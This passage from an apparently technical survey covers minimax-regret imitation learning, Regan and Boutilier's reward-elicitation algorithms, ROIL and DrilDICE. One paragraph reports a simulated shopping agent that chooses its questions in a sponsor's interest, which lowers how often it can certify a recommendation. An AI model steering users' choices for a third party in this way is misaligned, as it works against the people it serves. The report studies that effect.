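|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viano and colleagues, tasks of $H$ steps | Linear transitions and reward | Shortfall under the true reward | $dH^2/\epsilon^2$ | $d^3H^4/\epsilon^2$ |
| Li and colleagues | Known classes contain the true reward and transitions | Worst-case expert-relative regret | $1/\epsilon^2$, or $1/\epsilon$ if the expert's return doesn't vary | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
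| Zhou and colleagues | Fixed penalties on reward and policy | Error in the penalised game | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Known environment, linear reward, randomness bonus | Excess divergence from the expert's trajectories | $1/\epsilon$ | None |

For $\epsilon=0.01$, a rate of $1/\epsilon$ means about 100 runs, and $1/\epsilon^2$ about 10,000. But the rates in the table apply to different kinds of error, so they can't be compared directly.

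In Li and colleagues' result, the number of demonstrations adversarial imitation needs also depends on the variance $\sigma_E^2$ of the expert's return and the size of the reward class, whereas the number cloning needs depends on the size of the policy class. Adversarial imitation therefore needs fewer demonstrations when the designer knows a lot about the reward. If only one reward is possible, it needs none, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. Cloning has the advantage when the expert follows a simple deterministic rule in an unpredictable environment. It then needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ demonstrations because it only has to learn the actions, while the adversarial method needs $1/\epsilon^2$ because it also has to estimate how often the expert reaches each state. Li and colleagues also prove that any imitation method needs at least order $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$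 demonstrations in the worst case.

Zhou and colleagues obtain a faster rate by changing the game. They add a quadratic penalty on the reward and another penalty for moving the policy away from a reference policy. A version with a single number shows why this helps. Suppose the expert and the agent differ by $g$ on one feature, and the adversary chooses a weight $w$ with a quadratic penalty. Its best payoff is

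$$\max_w\Big[wg-\frac{\alpha}{2}w^2\Big]=\frac{g^2}{2\alpha}.$$

The penalised payoff depends on the square of the gap. With $\alpha=1$, the gap can be about 0.014 when the payoff is 0.0001. Estimating $g$ from $N$ recordings typically gives an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the squared error is of order $1/N$. Zhou and colleagues state that their rate doesn't carry over to the ordinary imitation gap, for which a random expert can require order $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations. The penalties also shift the solution, so the learner may not match the expert exactly even with unlimited data.

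Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's $1/\epsilon$ rate is also for a squared error. With $n$ demonstrations, the squared error in the reward weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the error itself takes four times as many demonstrations. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors in deterministic environments where the model fits the expert. Their own rate doesn't require the model to fit the expert, and when it doesn't fit, the learner approaches the best available approximation. But they assume that every change in the weights changes the optimal behaviour. This excludes potential shaping and constant rewards, so the method recovers a unique reward only because the choice of features has already removed the ambiguity.

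With unlimited data, this min-max method is also provably equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely. With finite data, the two are equivalent if the environment is deterministic. If the environment is random, the maximum-likelihood problem is generally non-convex, while the min-max problem remains convex and is easier to solve.

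### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

A learner may be unable to match the expert however much data it has. Suppose the agent in the two-feature example can only follow A, B or mixtures of them, and doesn't know the signs. Its best choice is again A with probability 4/7, which leaves a worst-case expert-relative regret of $5/7$ that more demonstrations would not reduce.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that a learner in this position can still use demonstrations efficiently if it knows the environment. Their algorithm STILE compares every pair of policies in a finite class $\Pi$ and picks one whose shortfall is, with high probability, at most

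$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert d_\pi-d_{\pi_E}\rVert_1$$

plus an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ demonstrations. Here the occupancies sum to 1. The first term is the price of the learner's limits. Comparing every pair is impossible for a neural network, though, and a lower bound by Jia and coauthors shows that without further assumptions the computation can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the learner can ask how good any action would be for the expert.

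Their practical method, GUITAR, avoids some of this search by starting practice runs in the middle of the task, in states taken from the demonstrations. With unlimited expert data and rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall after $n$ rounds is at most

$$H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}}.$$

The term $\epsilon_\Pi$ measures how much of the best possible improvement in the expert's states is beyond the learner's policies, in the worst case over rewards. Better planning reduces $\epsilon$ and more rounds reduce the last term, but $\epsilon_\Pi$ is fixed by the learner and the task. If $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays bounded and planning is accurate to within $1/H$, the shortfall grows only in proportion to $H$.

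Starting from the expert's states is less useful if the learner can't reach them. A humanoid robot might practise putting a basketball in the hoop from a point near the rim, even though it can't jump that high. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add states from other recordings, such as those of a less skilled robot with the same body. They prove that this reduces the data needed if the recordings cover the states that the learner's best policy would visit. In their maze experiments, a barrier kept the learner from following the expert's route, and practising from states it could reach worked better than practising from the expert's states.

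## Computing a minimax-regret policy exactly and asking questions to lower the regret

If the designer compares the agent with the best achievable policy instead of with the expert, the worst reward is much harder to find. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier gave an exact algorithm for this problem and used its output to decide what to ask a person about the reward.

### Alternating between a policy and its worst reward

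The algorithm assumes known transitions and a bounded polytope of rewards, the set of rewards satisfying a finite list of linear inequalities. An inequality can come from the designer's bounds on a single reward, from a person's answer to a question, or from observed behaviour, as in Huang and colleagues' maximin method.

Let $f$ be the occupancy of the agent's policy and $g$ the occupancy of a rival policy. The minimax-regret policy solves

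$$\text{minimise }\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad r\cdot g-r\cdot f\le\delta\ \text{ for every rival } g \text{ and every } r\in\mathcal R,$$

along with the balance equations that make $f$ a valid occupancy. This program is linear in $f$ and $\delta$, but it has infinitely many constraints. Only the rewards at the corners of the polytope matter, each paired with its own best policy, but there are usually too many corners to list. With separate upper and lower bounds on 50 state-action pairs, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

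Regan and Boutilier therefore generate constraints only as they need them, using a technique called Benders' decomposition:

1. The master problem finds the best policy against a short list of rewards and rivals.
2. The subproblem searches the whole polytope for the reward and rival that give this policy the largest regret.
3. If that regret equals the master problem's value, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new pair to the list and returns to step 1.

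In the two-route example, $p$ is the probability of taking the expert's route. When the list is empty, any policy is acceptable, so suppose the agent starts by copying the expert.

| Round | Rewards on the list | $p$ | Worst regret on the list | Worst regret in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | – | 20, under $w_2$ |
| 2 | $w_2$ | 0 | 0 | 10, under $w_1$ |
| 3 | $w_2$, $w_1$ | 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67, under either |

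The master problem's value is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because leaving out constraints can only weaken the adversary. The subproblem's value is an upper bound, because it is the worst-case regret of an actual policy. A designer can therefore stop early and still know how much the current policy's worst-case regret could exceed the minimum. In twenty random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between the bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds.

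The solution usually randomises, and *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that hedging generally requires this. If the agent must use a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) can find the best one.

### Why finding the worst reward is hard

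The master problem is about as easy as ordinary planning. The subproblem is harder because it maximises the regret $J^*(r)-r\cdot f$ over the polytope, and the regret is convex in the reward. It is convex because $J^*(r)$ is the largest of many linear functions, one for each policy. A convex function can have local maxima at many corners of the polytope, so a search that only moves uphill may stop at one that isn't the global maximum.

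This can happen even with two routes. Suppose $p=1/2$ and the set contains every weighted average of $w_1$ and $w_2$. The regret is 5 at $w_1$ and 10 at $w_2$, but it is zero at the average that puts two thirds of the weight on $w_1$, where both routes earn 90. A search that starts near $w_1$ climbs to 5 and stops. Regan and Boutilier also tried alternating between finding the best rival for the current reward and finding the worst reward for the current rival. Starting from $w_1$, this method also stops at 5, because the best rival takes the expert's route and the worst reward for that rival is $w_1$ again.

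The difficulty comes from the number of corners of the reward set. If the designer can list them all, they can plan for each corner separately and then solve a single linear program. But when inequalities define the set, the number of corners can grow exponentially, and Xu and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard in this case.

Ordinary dynamic programming doesn't help either, because it works backwards through the task and would choose the worst reward at each stage separately. Suppose the agent makes the same trip twice, taking the expert's route first and the other route second. Its total regret is 10 under $w_1$ and 20 under $w_2$. Choosing the worst reward for each trip separately would use $w_2$ for the first and $w_1$ for the second, which gives a regret of 30. No single reward in the set produces that figure, so the policy would be optimised against a case that can't occur.

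Regan and Boutilier's mixed-integer program keeps the reward the same throughout. It chooses a reward $r$, the rival's values $V$ and $Q$, and a variable $I(s,a)$ that is 1 if the rival takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. With $\mu_0$ as the distribution of starting states, it maximises $\sum_s\mu_0(s)V(s)-r\cdot f$ subject to

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),$$

$$Q(s,a)\le V(s)\le Q(s,a)+\big(1-I(s,a)\big)M(s,a),$$

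with exactly one action chosen in each state. The second line stops the program from inflating $V$. For the chosen action, $I=1$ and the two inequalities force $V(s)=Q(s,a)$. For the others, $M(s,a)$ is a constant large enough that the upper limit has no effect.

The program needs one yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so solving it exactly is feasible only for small problems. A faster approximation lets $I$ take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program. If $I$ is one half for each action in a state with two actions, $V$ can exceed both actions' true values by as much as half of $M$. Regan and Boutilier therefore discard $V$, keep only the reward from the solution, and plan for that reward to find the rival's true return.

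In the paper's tests, the approximate minimax regret was off by less than 10% on average. However, the approximate subproblem finds a reward that is in the set but may not be the worst one, so the reported regret can be too low and is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

### Questions that reduce the regret

If the smallest achievable worst-case regret is too large, the designer has to learn more about the reward. Regan and Boutilier consider questions of the form "is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?" A yes raises the lower bound on $r(s,a)$, and a no reduces the upper bound. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, but one can turn the question into a choice. With the worst outcome valued at 0 and the best at 1, the person chooses between getting the outcome in question for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $b$ and the worst otherwise. Because every question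 uses the same best and worst outcomes, the answers also determine the relative scale of the rewards, which demonstrations do not.

In the two-route example, let the set contain every average of $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the expert's route is worth between 70 and 100 and the other route is always worth 90. The designer asks whether the expert's route is worth at least 85, the midpoint. If the answer is no, the other route is better and the regret falls to zero. If the answer is yes, an agent that takes the expert's route with probability $p$ has a regret of $10(1-p)$ if that route is worth 100 and $5p$ if it is worth 85. The larger of the two is smallest at $p = 2/3$, where the worst regret is 3.33. Asking whether the expert's route is worth at least 90 would instead bring the regret to zero after either answer, even though the route's exact value would still be unknown.

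A larger task has many rewards to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing one, both of which set $b$ to the midpoint of the remaining interval:

- **Halve the largest gap:** ask about the state-action pair whose upper and lower bounds are furthest apart.
- **Current solution:** multiply each gap by how often the current minimax-regret policy or its worst-case rival visits the pair, whichever is greater, and ask about the largest product.

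Suppose one reward is uncertain by 10, but neither policy has a discounted visit count above 0.1 for its state-action pair. Another reward is uncertain by 3, and one of the policies has a discounted count of 2 for its pair. Multiplying each uncertainty by the larger visit count gives 1 and 6, so the current-solution rule selects the second reward, while the other rule selects the first. If neither policy ever visits a pair, no answer about its reward can change the current policy's regret against the other policy.

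In the twenty random problems, the designer started with random bounds on each of the 50 rewards. Regan and Boutilier combined each rule with both minimax-regret and maximin policies. Minimax regret with the current-solution rule reached zero worst-case regret in fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per reward, meaning the policy was optimal under every reward function the bounds still allowed. The policy was already close to optimal under the true reward function after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions were needed to prove it.

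Most of the uncertainty about the reward turned out not to matter. Under the current-solution rule, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length when questioning ended, compared with 15.6% when the designer halved the largest gap. The current-solution rule skipped most state-action pairs and asked up to eight questions about a few important ones.

Maximin lost more under the true reward and, after the earliest questions, also did worse on the worst-case return, the measure it maximises. One reason is that when each reward has separate bounds, the worst case for every policy puts every reward at its lower bound. A maximin agent therefore plans as if the lower bounds were the true rewards, and an answer that only reduces an upper bound doesn't change its policy.

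The second test was a computing task in which the agent divided three units of resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 states and 10 actions, so there were 900 rewards. No person has to answer the questions, but each answer requires heavy simulation to work out a server's benefit from an allocation. With minimax regret and the current-solution rule, both the worst-case and the true regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. These covered about 107 state-action pairs, or 12% of the total, compared with 68% for maximin with the same rule. Regan and Boutilier used the linear approximation here, so the worst-case figure may be too low, but the true regret doesn't depend on the approximation.

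These experiments started from random bounds rather than demonstrations, so they don't show how many questions a designer would save by watching an expert first. The simulated answers were also always correct, but a person might call a state good because it leads to other good states, when the question is only about its immediate reward. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this problem but don't solve it.

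One wrong answer can exclude the true reward and invalidate the guarantee. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* allows for small errors by adding a margin $\delta$. If a person prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, the method concludes only that the value of $x$ is at least the value of $y$ minus $\delta$. This protects against mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, but not against a person misunderstanding the question. Participants in the study each answered about 40 questions comparing pairs of hypothetical outcomes for a transplant system.

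### Listing the policies that could be best

The mixed-integer program searches for a rival among all policies, but most can be ruled out. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy non-dominated if it is optimal under at least one reward in the set, and the worst-case rival is always one of these. With a complete list of non-dominated policies, the subproblem becomes one small linear program per policy, which finds the reward that gives that policy its largest lead over the agent. On problems with three to seven states, this method took roughly a tenth of the time of the mixed-integer program.

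Their algorithm for making the list, πWitness, starts with the best policy for an arbitrary reward. For each policy on the list, it tries changing one action in one state and then following the policy as before. It uses a linear program to search for a reward under which this changed policy beats every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm finds the best policy for that reward and adds it to the list. The list is complete when no such change helps.

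The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the list, but the list may be very long. Its length depends mainly on how many numbers define the reward. The table gives averages over twenty random problems with 64 states.

| Numbers that define the reward | Non-dominated policies | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
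| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states matters much less. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of non-dominated policies only from 3.5 to 11.3. A designer who can describe the reward with a few features can therefore handle a much larger environment.

An incomplete list can also be good enough. Suppose that, under every reward in the set, the best policy on the list comes within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable return. The computed minimax regret is then at most $\epsilon$ too low, and the resulting policy's worst regret is at most $2\epsilon$ above the minimum. In problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, a list of 500 policies brought the error in the minimax regret below 2%. Building the list took under two hours, but the designer can do this before questioning begins. Each later calculation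 of the minimax regret took less than half a second.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives a faster way to make the list. Each non-dominated policy is optimal in one region of the polytope, and neighbouring regions share a boundary. In the two-route example, the expert's route is best when $w_1$ has more than two thirds of the weight, and the other route is best when it has less. The algorithm starts in one region, crosses each boundary and plans for a reward on the other side, until it finds no new policies. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of policies.

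Oh and Kim also tested an approximate version of their method that follows random straight lines through the polytope. On problems with 64 states and an average of about 10,700 non-dominated policies, it came within 5% of the minimax regret in 26 seconds. πWitness, stopped early, took 243 seconds to reach the same accuracy but needed only about 72 policies, compared with 730 for the approximate method.

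Each answer from the user shrinks the set of possible rewards, so some policies on the list can no longer be optimal. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, remove these policies between questions and add new ones in their place. To choose an addition, they divide the possible rewards into regions according to which listed policy is best. The list's error is convex within each region, so it is largest at a corner. Planning for the reward at the corner with the largest error gives the most useful new policy and a bound on the remaining error.

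They tested this on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver. The reward, defined by twelve unknown numbers, weighs finishing the task against delays and interruptions. The list started with less than 5% of the non-dominated policies, but updating it during ten-second pauses for the user's answers led to an optimal policy after about 60 questions. With a fixed list, the bound on the regret stopped falling after roughly 40 questions, at about 18% of its initial value.

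### Asking people to compare behaviour

Many people would find it easier to choose between two drives than to judge a lottery over the reward for one action. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show a user two paths, each optimal under some plausible reward. They pick the pair in which each path does worst under the reward for which the other is optimal, giving less weight to rewards that earlier answers made unlikely. Either answer rules out a mistake that could have led to high regret.

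They compared this method with one that chooses questions to gain the most information about the reward weights. Both did about equally well on a simple driving task with four features. In a second task, a robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. The regret method found the user's preferred path in nearly all trials after five questions, while the information method still had an average error of about 15% in the path's cost after eight. Neither method estimated the weights well.

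The regret method's questions were also easier to answer. In the simple driving task, simulated users gave the correct answer 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the information method, because the two paths in each question differed more in quality. But Wilde and colleagues use regret only to choose the questions. After the questions, the robot follows the best path for the average of the plausible weights, so the result has no worst-case guarantee. They didn't test the method with real people.

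Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, run an ordinary planning algorithm and question a tutor only when the algorithm can't continue without an answer. They prove that the number of questions needed to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2020) chooses the question expected to reduce regret the most. This requires probabilities for the possible answers, which a worst-case method doesn't need.

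A robot can also use minimax regret to choose which question to ask. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, studies a robot that knows its goal but not which side effects its user would accept. The robot changes nothing without permission and can ask once, about a limited number of features. Suppose that crossing a carpet would save 10 minutes, moving a box would save 4, and the robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids crossing it but would have allowed moving the box, a regret of 4 minutes. If it asks about the box, the worst-case regret is 10 minutes, so it should ask about the carpet. Zhang and colleagues speed up the search by ignoring features that no optimal policy would change, such as a box far from any useful route.

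The choice of questions matters even if every answer is honest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping agent that asks the user which of two features matters more, then recommends one of two products or neither. The agent certifies a recommendation if its worst-case regret, over all the feature weights consistent with the answer, is at most 0.05. Neutral questions led to a certificate in 34 of 40 cases, but questions chosen in a sponsor's interest led to one in only 16. When the agent also asked a neutral question in the other 24 cases, average regret fell to 0.0008, the same as if it had asked the neutral question from the start.

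## Learning from incomplete or unrepresentative demonstrations

Often the learner cannot ask anyone about the reward and has only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. Even if every recorded action is correct, the recordings can mislead, because they may show some states more or less frequently than the expert visits them and may omit others entirely.

### Correct actions in the wrong proportions

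*ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways demonstrations can be incomplete or unrepresentative. A teacher may concentrate on the hardest parts of a task, the expert may start from different places than the learner will, or the data may consist of separate state-action pairs instead of whole runs. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds the example of a sensor that keeps breaking down in summer.

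Methods that match visit frequencies can then fail even when the data show the right action in every state. Doko and colleagues prove this with a two-state example. In state 1, where the agent starts, action 1 keeps it there and action 2 moves it to state 2, which it can't leave. (The original also gives action 1 a small chance of slipping into state 2.) The expert always takes action 1. The data contain one demonstration in each state, so the estimated frequencies give the two states equal weight. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted visits are:

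| | State 1, action 1 | State 1, action 2 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate from the data | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Closest achievable match | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

No policy can achieve the estimate, because the agent has to take action 2 to reach state 2. The linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire, with feature weights of either sign, returns the policy in the last row. It takes action 2 in state 1 about one time in eleven, although the only demonstration there shows action 1. If the reward is 1 for taking action 1 in state 1 and zero otherwise, this policy earns half as much as the expert. GAIL without its randomness bonus gives almost the same policy. Repeating the two demonstrations a thousand times would not change these results.

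Such failures also occur in larger problems. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) reports that a family of frequency-matching methods gives unstable results when the recorded trajectories are incomplete.

Behaviour cloning solves the two-state example, since it only needs the action in each state. But if the cloned policy can't fit every state, the proportions of states in the recordings matter again. An example from Seo and colleagues shows this, here with ten steps and a reward of 1 for each action that matches the expert's. The cloned policy errs half the time in the starting state, and an error there takes it to a state where it errs for the rest of the run. It earns 5 on average, while the expert earns 10. If only 1% of the recordings come from the starting state and none from the state where the policy gets stuck, the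 policy still agrees with 99.5% of the data.

### Hedging over every expert that fits the data

ROIL, short for robust offline imitation learning, ignores the frequencies and keeps the actions. Let $\Pi(D)$ be the set of policies that take the demonstrated action in every demonstrated state and do anything at all elsewhere. A deterministic expert's policy is always in this set. ROIL then solves

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi(D)}\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi(D)}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J(\pi',r)-J(\pi,r)\big].$$

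The adversary chooses both the reward and the expert, who can be any policy in $\Pi(D)$, the set of policies that would have produced the same data. The benchmark $b(r)$ is therefore the best return of any policy in $\Pi(D)$. If the data cover every state, this set contains only the expert, and the objective is expert-relative regret. If there are no data, it contains every policy, and the objective is minimax regret. Most datasets fall between these two cases.

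In earlier sections, demonstrations narrowed the set of rewards. Basic ROIL, however, doesn't assume that the expert is any good, so it can't infer anything about the reward from the expert's choices. It also has to repeat every demonstrated action, including the mistakes.

An expert who randomises may take different actions in the same state, which no policy in $\Pi(D)$ can reproduce. For such experts, Doko and colleagues suggest requiring the learner's action probabilities in each state to be close to the observed proportions.

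### Reducing the problem to a linear program

The objective looks hard to compute because the adversary maximises over a policy and a reward at once, and the return multiplies the two together. Doko and colleagues get round this in four steps:

1. Replace each policy with its occupancy measure. A policy agrees with the data exactly when its occupancy is zero for every other action in a demonstrated state, and this is a linear constraint. Call the set of such occupancies $\Upsilon$.
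2. Assume that the reward is linear in $k$ known features, with absolute weights that sum to at most 1. For a fixed learner, the regret is again convex in the weights, so its maximum is at a corner of this L1 ball.
3. List the corners. Each one puts a weight of 1 or −1 on a single feature, so there are only $2k$. For each corner $w$, find the best return $b(w)$ among the policies that agree with the data.
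4. With $\mu_u$ as the feature totals of occupancy $u$, solve the linear program

$$\text{minimise } t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge b(w)-w\cdot\mu_u\ \text{ for every corner } w,\qquad u\in\Upsilon.$$

Regan and Boutilier couldn't use this shortcut because their reward sets had too many corners to list. With ten features, the L1 ball has 20 corners, while a set that allows each weight to be anywhere between −1 and 1 has 1,024. The L1 ball is chosen to make computation easier, and as with other normalisations, a different choice could lead to a different policy.

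Suppose there are two features, and the policies that agree with the data are A with totals (2, 1), B with totals (6, 3), C with totals (4, 7), and their mixtures. A mixture of 30% A, 30% B and 40% C has totals (4, 4). Its regret at the four corners is:

| Weights | Best return among consistent policies | Return of the mixture | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | −4 | 2 |
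| (0, 1) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −4 | 3 |

The second total ranges from 1 to 7, so every policy is at least 3 away from one end of the range, and no policy can have a worst-case regret below 3. On a graph of the two totals, the solution is the centre of the smallest square that contains all the consistent policies. With more features, the square becomes a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent. This point is called a Chebyshev centre, and it need not be unique. For example, an equal mixture of A and C has totals (3, 4) and the same worst-case regret, so the objective does not fully determine the totals for features with narrower ranges.

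Lazzati and Metelli apply the same geometry to rewards, choosing the reward that minimises the largest distance to any feasible reward. They show that this reward can lie outside the feasible set. ROIL avoids the equivalent problem by requiring its policy to agree with the data.

The optimal $t$ also bounds how far the learner's return can fall below the expert's, provided that the expert is deterministic, the true reward is in the set, and the transition model is correct. When the data cover every state, $t$ is zero and the solution is the expert's policy.

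### States that nobody demonstrated

When the data have gaps, $t$ can be too large to be useful. In Doko and colleagues' three-state example, the agent starts in state 1. Action 1 leads to state 2, which gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, and action 2 leads to state 3, which gives a reward of −1 per step for ever. With $\gamma=0.9$, the two actions have discounted returns of 9 and −9. There is a single feature, equal to 1 in state 2 and −1 in state 3, and the learner doesn't know whether higher values are good or bad. The expert goes to state 2, but the data contain only its actions after it gets there.

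The policies consistent with the data have feature totals from −9 to 9. ROIL picks the middle, 0, by taking each action in state 1 half the time. Its worst-case regret is 9, and it actually earns 9 less than the expert.

A cloned policy that acts at random in unfamiliar states would do the same here. The methods differ when the actions are divided less evenly between the next states. If state 1 had one action leading to state 2 and two leading to state 3, the random policy would go to state 3 two thirds of the time and have a worst-case regret of 12. ROIL would still go to each state half the time, because it balances outcomes rather than actions.

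Frequency matching would get the original example right. All the data come from state 2, which suggests that the expert usually goes there. Doko and colleagues therefore allow ROIL to use the estimated frequencies when the designer has some confidence in them. The extra constraint keeps only policies whose feature totals are within $\epsilon$ of the estimate $\hat\mu_E$. Here the estimate is 10 and the closest achievable total is 9. Setting $\epsilon=1$ leaves only the policy that always goes to state 2. With $\epsilon=2$, totals between 8 and 9 remain, and ROIL goes to state 2 about 97% of the time. For every reward in the set, the learner's return then satisfies

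$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\le\max_i|\mu_{E,i}-\hat\mu_{E,i}|+\epsilon.$$

The bound is only as good as the estimated totals, and it is essentially the same as the one for the matching method.

Another option, ROIL-P, assumes that the expert is close to optimal, so it prunes any reward under which the estimated behaviour falls short of the optimum by more than a tolerance. In the example, if the feature had a weight of −1, the recorded behaviour would earn −10 when 9 was available. With zero tolerance, ROIL-P prunes every negative weight, and the agent goes to state 2. Pruning allows a demonstration in one state to affect the agent's choices in another.

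But both remedies depend on the estimated frequencies that ROIL was designed to avoid. Suppose a teacher gives demonstrations only in state 3, to show what to do if the agent ends up there. The estimated total is now −10, so both remedies send the agent to state 3, and it earns 18 less than the expert. Basic ROIL still splits its choice and earns 9 less. A designer should therefore find out why the demonstrations cover the states they do before using either remedy.

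### Experiments on a large grid

Doko and colleagues tested the methods on a 40×40 grid in which the reward depended on the colour of each square. They drew the colour weights at random for each run and gave the expert an optimal policy. Moves occasionally took the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. On-policy data came from the expert's trajectories. For off-policy data, an agent moved at random, and the expert supplied the correct action in each state it visited.

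The experiments compared ROIL and ROIL-P with GAIL, the linear program, and a simple form of behavioural cloning that acts at random in states without a demonstration. The datasets had up to 10,000 samples, and the results are averages over ten random seeds.

| Method | On-policy data | Off-policy data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Very good, and better with more data | Poor, and more data did not reliably help |
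| ROIL | Good, but cautious with little data | Good, but cautious with little data |
| ROIL-P | Better than ROIL | Better than ROIL |

We would expect this caution from the three-state example, since a small dataset leaves most of the grid without a demonstration. Pruning then helps because the learner can use colour to generalise from one part of the grid to another. If the expert avoids red squares in one corner, a learner that assumes the expert is competent can avoid them elsewhere.

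The off-policy results for large datasets are weaker evidence about the worst-case objective. The grid has only 1,600 squares, so 10,000 samples amount to about six per square. If the samples cover nearly every square, simple cloning can also recover the expert's policy. The comparison is also lenient because the cloning baseline acts at random on new squares, while many cloning methods would generalise from a square's colours or position.

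ROIL-P's linear program is also no longer exact, because the pruned set does not have a short list of corners. Doko and colleagues instead draw random reward weights and set the tolerance to keep 10% of them. The program then minimises worst-case regret only over those samples and their averages. The 10% is set without regard to how good the expert is, so the true reward may be among those discarded.

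A second test environment was a small driving simulator with other cars to avoid and a penalty for leaving the road, but the main paper plots only the grid results. Both environments have finitely many states and known transition probabilities. Doko and colleagues leave continuous states and neural networks to future work.

### Keeping the averages when the actions are noisy

ROIL treats every recorded action as correct, which is risky if some are mistakes. An earlier paper, *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021), avoids this assumption by training the learner against an imaginary demonstrator, who may follow any policy whose feature totals match those in the recordings. The demonstrator tries to maximise a chosen measure of the difference between their behaviours, and the learner tries to minimise it. On a map, for example, the measure could be the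 squared distance between the two agents' positions.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning already protects against a worst case when the learner's loss is measured as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's trajectory. Under this measure, the demonstrator that is hardest to predict behaves as randomly as the recorded totals allow. The learner's best response is to predict exactly that behaviour, as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does.

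An earlier algorithm for this game built a list of deterministic policies, and the list could grow exponentially. Bashiri and colleagues instead use occupancies to solve the game as a convex problem whose size grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and time steps. On their largest grid problem, their method took 881 seconds, compared with 4,970 for the earlier algorithm, with almost the same loss.

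Another test used a simulated three-lane highway with demonstrations from a noisy driver. Two other methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, got worse as the number of noisy demonstrations grew. The worst-case regret method performed well on the original road and on four new ones. But it relies on the recorded feature totals, so unrepresentative states can distort its results, as they do for other methods that match these totals.

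Another approach is to decide which demonstrations to trust. In *Optimal Robust Maximum Entropy Behavioral Cloning*, Mikulis-Borsoi (2026) selects demonstrations with an exact optimisation method and finds that this method resists corrupted data in several settings. It can fail when the bad demonstrations resemble one another.

### Reweighting the recordings in larger problems

Seo and colleagues' method, DrilDICE, works with neural networks and needs neither a reward set nor a model of the transitions. Its adversary picks the states on which to judge the learner:

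$$\min_\pi\max_d\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(\pi(s),\pi_E(s))\big]-\alpha D(d\,\|\,d_D).$$

Here $\ell$ measures the learner's error in a state, $d_D$ is the distribution of the data, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for moving $d$ away from $d_D$. Without restrictions, the adversary could put all its weight on the state where the learner does worst. DrilDICE therefore requires $d$ to satisfy the balance equations, so that some policy could produce it. The algorithm estimates the errors that follow from each recorded state, gives more weight to those that lead to large errors, and clones the expert's actions with those weights.

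The table shows two of the tests, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. In Four Rooms, a grid world, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 9% to 40%. For Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, they changed the mix of states in the data.

| Method | Four Rooms, average | Four Rooms, worst quarter of runs | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 88.5 | 55.3 | 22.9 |
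| Frequency matching | 89.7 | 59.6 | 30.2 |
| Worst-case weights without balance equations | 88.7 | 55.9 | 45.1 |
| Best-case weights with balance equations | 94.2 | 76.8 | 8.1 |
| DrilDICE | 95.0 | 80.2 | 73.7 |

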